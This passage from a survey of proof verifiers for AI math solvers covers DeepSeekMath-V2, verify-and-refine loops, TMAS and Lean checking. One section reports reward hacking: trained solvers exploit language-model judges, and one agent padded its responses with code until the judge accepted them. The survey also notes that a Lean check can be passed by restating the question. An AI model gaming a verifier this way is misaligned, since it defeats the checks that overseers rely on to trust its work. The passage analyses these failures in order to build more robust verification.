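| 32 billion | 72.5% | 82.4% | 70.2% | 81.3% |

On their own test set, which experts labelled, the largest verifier beat two of the models that had labelled its training data, GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.5%). This is plausible, since a unanimous verdict from several models is more reliable than one model's. The OPC figures are less impressive than they look, because a simple classifier that Mahdavi and colleagues trained on numerical summaries of OPC's text scored 75.3%, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter verifier. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on OPC itself.

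Yang and colleagues also tested proof selection on 18 problems from 2024 and 2025 contests, with 48 proofs for each problem. The smallest verifier chose better proofs than its base model did, and it matched or beat some leading closed models. These problems were newer than the training problems but came from the same kinds of contest, so this test doesn't show that the verifier's skill transfers to harder problems either.

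### DeepSeekMath-V2

The verifiers discussed so far learned from a fixed set of labels. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) kept adding harder proofs to the verifier's training data as their solver improved.

They collected 17,503 proof problems from online contest archives, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them 0, 0.5 or 1, on much the same scale as the judge in TMAS. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and then predicts its score. If it predicts s′ and the experts gave s, its reward is

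1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it follows the required format.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score of 0 while inventing the reason. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the increase is weak evidence on its own that the criticisms improved.

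The solver then trains with the verifier's score as its main reward. It also has to review its own proof, and the review counts for 24% of the reward. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the solver gets nothing when its review gives the proof full marks, and 0.24 when its review describes the flaw accurately. A correct proof with an accurate review gets 1. Without this training, the solver tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

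As the solver improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the old labels no longer cover them. Shao and colleagues label new proofs by spending more compute on checking:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score found, the proof gets that score.
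4. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are thrown away.

If a single analysis catches a subtle error 10% of the time, at least three out of 64 analyses will catch it in 96% of cases. Accepting any objection would also let in many false alarms, as with the juries on Hard2Verify, so the meta-verifier checks the objections and removes the false ones. Checking a stated objection is easier than finding it, which makes this a sensible use of compute. The verifier is then trained on the resulting labels to find in one attempt errors that previously took dozens.

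In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts'. But if the verifier never detects a particular error, all 64 analyses miss it, the procedure labels the proof 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept that error.

For the hardest contests, the system began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses per proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the proofs it finally chose.

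| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are gold-medal scores, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks. For the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. A selector needs this ability most, because it can then detect when the pool contains no correct proof.

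These results show that a trained verifier can work at olympiad level. Its training problems were already mostly from olympiads and team selection tests, so this doesn't test how well it works on problems beyond its training data. The scores also depend on a strong solver and many rounds of revision, so they don't measure how much the verifier's selection contributed.

### When the solver learns to exploit the verifier

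Training a solver on a verifier's scores is a harder test of the verifier than using the scores only to select from the solver's existing solutions, because training changes the solver to produce more solutions that score highly. If the verifier accepts a particular fallacy, training rewards the solver for producing it, and the fallacy becomes more frequent.

The precision ceiling also applies to rewards on hard problems. In the earlier example with a 1% solve rate, about 92% of the accepted proofs would be flawed. Random errors mostly cancel out in training, as in Hou's experiment, but errors that the solver can learn to trigger don't.

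*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to exploit language-model judges that have no special training in judging mathematics. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a case outside mathematics, in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its responses until the judge wrongly accepted them. Adding a check of the response's style stopped this, but the fix depended on people noticing that the output looked strange, which a subtle gap in a proof wouldn't.

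Using a weak verifier instead of a strong one is riskier on difficult problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule-based verifier and two language models as sources of reward for a 4-billion-parameter solver. Using a strong model as the verifier mattered much more when the answers were hard to check.

Shao and colleagues use the most direct safeguard, retraining the verifier on the improved solver's proofs. Any new trick the solver uses to fool the verifier then becomes training data, provided that repeated checking can expose it. Their best evidence that the solver learned more than tricks is the expert grading of its contest proofs. The solver's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems and its improvement from repeated revision are weaker evidence, because their own verifier scored both. A solver trained to satisfy that verifier would do well even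 if it had learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Shao and colleagues also don't compare their solver with one trained against a fixed verifier, so the benefit of retraining is unknown.

Yang and colleagues guarded against a different risk, collapse during the verifier's training. They had another model check the verifier's reasoning for repetition, irrelevant text and hasty conclusions, and gave flagged responses no reward even if the verdict was right. This prevented most of the collapses that had interrupted earlier training, but it doesn't show whether a solver could fool the finished verifier.

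Mahdavi and colleagues' balanced test could help detect a failing judge during training. If a judge accepts more and more proofs but can't separate right answers from wrong ones, its rising scores probably reflect style. They also had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard US olympiad problems, all with critical errors, and it accepted 7, or about 15%. Giving it a correct solution or taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this. The proofs came from GPT-OSS, a weaker model that hadn't trained against GPT-5, so the false accept rate on such problems may be higher for a solver that has.

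### Direct tests of transfer

Recent work has produced better training data for proofs, but it still doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effects of other changes. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. The trained verifier reads ordinary proofs without needing Lean. With the same training budget, verifiers trained on these labels beat ones trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks and selected better proofs.

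That result is promising for a field with few labels, but the two training sets differ in the kind of problem as well as the source of the labels. *LeanPRM* doesn't include a verifier trained on the same proofs with a language model's labels, so exact labels may account for only part of the gain. The wrong steps also come only from Claude's mistakes, so they may not include errors that other solvers make.

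*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) sorts its problems by difficulty into those that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts and those it never solved. The test set has about 150 problems from each group, excluding any that closely resemble training problems. However, the verifier trains on both groups, so the results can't show how much worse a verifier does when the hardest problems are missing from training.

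## Repairing solutions and checking formal proofs

A selector can return only solutions already in the pool, however accurate its verifier is. The solver can also use the verifier's criticisms to write a better solution, as in DeepSeekMath-V2's rounds of revision. For proofs in a formal language, a proof checker can replace the learned verifier.

### The verify-and-refine loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a repair loop from prompts alone. One model plays every role:

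1. The solver writes a solution.
2. The solver reviews and improves its own draft.
3. The verifier checks the solution step by step and lists the problems it finds.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the list and deletes false alarms.
5. The solver revises the solution in response, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes all of five checks and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

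The verifier separates critical errors, such as a false claim, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, it skips everything that depends on the error. After a gap, it assumes the missing claim and keeps checking, so one pass can find several faults.

Some of the loop's benefit may come from extra reasoning rather than from the criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft, which was usually poor. Step 2 lets it use up to 32,768 more tokens before any checking begins.

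The loop solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick the most promising one for human grading. The selected solutions scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5. The paper reports an accuracy of about 85.7% for the loop, although five full solutions out of six would be 83.3%.

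The comparison with best-of-32 doesn't control for compute, because Huang and Yang ran the loop "some number of times" on each problem and don't give the number. In their first experiments, Gemini solved two of the problems with hints (to use induction on one and coordinates on the other), and solving them without hints took more compute. The results show what the loop can achieve with enough runs, but not that it beats best-of-32 with the same compute.

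MathArena later ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students. Gemini scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it. This is stronger evidence, because other people ran the test and the contest took place after the code's release. But Gemini without the loop again used less compute.

### The same loop with a smaller model

In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used this loop with SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model. They had trained SU-01 to write, criticise and repair solutions, partly with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader. A run ends when a solution passes five checks in a row, when ten checks in a row fail, or after 30 rounds. The system makes up to ten runs per problem.

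| Test | Direct answer | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 21 of 42 points | 35 of 42 points |
| US olympiad 2026 | 15 of 42 points | 35 of 42 points |
| IMO-ProofBench | 57.6% | 70.2% |

On the US olympiad, 35 points equals the best score among 340 human contestants. The contest gains are less certain than the final scores, because an automatic grader marked the direct answers, while three olympiad gold medallists marked the loop's solutions and the lowest of their marks counted. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad proof problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both sets of answers, so the 12.6-point gain there comes from a cleaner comparison.

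None of these tests includes a best-of-N baseline with the same compute. On the US olympiad, the median first draft was 106,000 tokens long, the median revision 83,000 and the median check 28,700. At these lengths, a run with 30 checks and a revision between consecutive checks would generate about 3.4 million tokens, about as many as 32 first drafts.

Neither SU-01 nor any of the three models that Huang and Yang tested solved the sixth IMO problem. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The answer is 2,112. Gemini found an arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove it optimal, using the false claim that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. More rounds of repair are unlikely to help if the model keeps returning to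 an idea like this and can't find the error in it.

### Repair against a vote

Wu and colleagues also compared TMAS with a majority vote on their 50 hard problems from IMO-AnswerBench, this time using Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking for every role. Each round produces eight solutions and checks each one eight times. TMAS then updates two records for later attempts. One holds confirmed intermediate results and mistakes to avoid, and the other lists the general approaches already tried. Each new solution has an 80% chance of building on the previous round and the first record. Otherwise, the solver receives only the list of approaches and looks for a different one.

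Majority voting over 64 independent solutions got 24.0% of the problems right. The table gives the average accuracy of all the solutions in a round, so the figures don't depend on how well a selector chooses. RSE is an earlier method that also passes lessons from one round to the next.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 8 (64 solutions so far) | Round 20 (160 solutions so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision without a verifier | 8.3% | 16.5% | 24.2% |
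| Verify-and-refine | 8.2% | 22.4% | 31.1% |
| RSE | 10.5% | 31.9% | 38.0% |
| TMAS | 10.9% | 33.7% | 40.5% |

The verifier's feedback appears to add about seven points, the difference between the first two rows after 20 rounds. Sharing lessons between attempts adds at least as much. TMAS leads RSE by only 2.5 points, or little more than one problem.

The final scores weren't reached with the same compute as the vote either. With 64 solutions each, verify-and-refine was still slightly behind the vote, while TMAS was almost 10 points ahead. But TMAS had also run 512 checks. If a check takes 27% as much compute as a solution, as the median lengths for SU-01 suggest, one round of TMAS takes about as much as 25 solutions. The vote's compute would then allow two or three rounds of TMAS, which scored 22.1% after two and 25.9% after three, so TMAS and the vote would be about level at equal compute.

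TMAS has a clearer advantage at larger budgets. Its accuracy was still rising after round 8, whereas voting usually gains little beyond 64 samples. A fair test at that scale would give best-of-N several hundred solutions and a good verifier, but Wu and colleagues did not run one.

The problems also favour repair, because a smaller Qwen3 model had rarely solved them, and voting does badly when correct answers are rare. On 100 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, which were chosen differently, voting scored 30.3%, verify-and-refine 30.4% and TMAS 35.4%. The methods' scores barely differed on recent AIME and HMMT problems, which were easier for this model.

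### Answers missing from the first pool

Unlike selection, repair can produce answers that weren't in the first pool. For example, the solver kept getting 6 on the tiling problem whose answer is 12, because it assumed that the 2 × 1 tiles must stand upright. None of TMAS's eight solutions was correct in either of the first two rounds, so even a perfect selector would have failed. In the sixth round, one solution allowed horizontal tiles and got 12. TMAS recorded that a 2 × 2 block has three tilings, not two, and added a warning about the upright assumption. Four of the eight solutions were correct in the eleventh round and seven in the twelfth. A version without this record had no correct solutions in any of the rounds that Wu and colleagues report.

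The first correct solution came from an attempt that found the idea unaided, so the system still needed some luck. Repair then made the correct answer common, which made it much easier to select. The system can succeed only if the loop writes at least one correct solution, and a larger pool of independent attempts might have contained one too.

A simple model shows how repair can succeed on a problem with a very low solve rate. Suppose each round corrects a share c of the wrong solutions and spoils a share d of the correct ones. Over many rounds, the share of correct solutions approaches

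c/(c + d),

whatever it was at the start. If c is 5% and d is 2%, this limit is 71%, and accuracy reaches 55% after 20 rounds of repair even if every first draft was wrong. If false alarms lead the solver to spoil 10% of its correct solutions in each round, the limit falls to 33%. False rejections therefore matter more in repair than in selection from a large pool, where the solver can simply write another correct solution.

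### When the loop stops too early

Repair still depends on a verifier to judge when a solution is finished. If the verifier misses an error, the solver has nothing to fix and the repair loop returns a flawed solution.

Huang and Yang report that their verifier rarely misses critical errors and that a few more checks would very likely catch any it misses, but they didn't measure this. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 9% of flawed solutions, though with a different prompt. If each flawed solution had an independent 9% chance of passing each check, about six in a million would pass five checks, but if Gemini always overlooked the same errors, 9% would still pass. TMAS's verifier gave high scores to solutions of problems it never solved, which suggests that verifiers consistently overlook some errors.

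Repeating the loop until something passes makes this worse. Suppose the solver makes the same mistake in every draft and the verifier misses it in half of its checks. Five checks in a row would all miss it only 3% of the time. But the chance of five consecutive passes at some point in a run of 30 rounds is 37%, and the chance of this happening in at least one of ten such runs is 99%. The five-check rule is therefore much weaker for a system that can keep trying than for a single solution, for the same reason that best-of-N fails with a large pool.

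### Proofs that a program can check

A proof checker avoids this problem. Lean is a formal language for stating theorems and writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and rules of logic. It rejects a wrong proof of the stated theorem, however persuasive the proof looks or however hard the problem is.

A formal proof checker has a false accept rate f of zero, so its precision ceiling is 100% at any solve rate. If the solver writes a valid formal proof in 0.1% of attempts, 5,000 attempts give a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. With a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling at that solve rate would be 0.9%. A checker may reject a correct proof if it runs out of time, but the solver can then try again, as Stroebl and colleagues point out.

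On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed set of values, and each constraint links two variables so that any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. The theorem states that it is NP-hard to tell games in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from games in which only a tiny share can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard logic problem, into one of these two kinds of game.

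The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone yet understood any of the released proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards this result for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction bizarre. A human or AI judge would have had to follow the argument to grade it, whereas Lean only had to check each step.

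The release contained 372 results, not all of which have Lean versions. OpenAI warns in its notes that some of those without one "could have issues". Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and corrected 14 others because of sign errors. Lean would reject a derivation that depended on a wrong sign, but the written paper can still contain an error that its formal version doesn't.

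### Stating the right theorem

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what people intended. For example, if the formal version of the Unique Games theorem left out "polynomial-time", the theorem would be trivial, because the procedure could solve the 3SAT problem by brute force, however long that took, and output one of two ready-made games. Lean would accept the proof even though we would learn nothing about unique games from it.

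A person therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts 12 formal statements to read instead of 249 pages for OpenAI's earlier August 2026 release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One careful check of the statement also covers every attempt to prove it, whereas a learned verifier can make a new mistake on each attempt. But if the statement has a loophole, more attempts make it more likely that one will use it.

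When a problem requires finding an answer, a solver can pass Lean's check by restating the question. In the olympiad problem from the first section, the task is to find every sequence for which a suitable polynomial exists. A solver could answer "all sequences for which such a polynomial exists", and Lean would accept a one-line proof that this is correct. Someone therefore has to supply the expected answer in advance or check that the solver's answer is in an acceptable form.

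The solver also has to write the proof in Lean, which can be harder than writing it in ordinary language. Huang and Yang chose ordinary language because formal proofs are often long and most mathematicians can't read them. Suppose a solver finds a sound ordinary proof in 10% of its attempts but a complete Lean proof in only 0.5%. If a judge accepts 90% of sound ordinary proofs and 10% of flawed ones, half the proofs it accepts will be flawed, so the success rate can't rise above 50%. The Lean solver passes 50% after 139 attempts and keeps improving, so a perfect checker can make up for a large drop in the solve rate. With ten attempts, however, the Lean solver would succeed only 5% of the time.

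Most tasks have no such checker. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers on verification, and only eight used a verifier that never accepts a wrong solution, in every case a proof checker for mathematics. The other 12, on tasks such as programming, question answering and travel planning, relied on unit tests, language-model judges or other imperfect checks.
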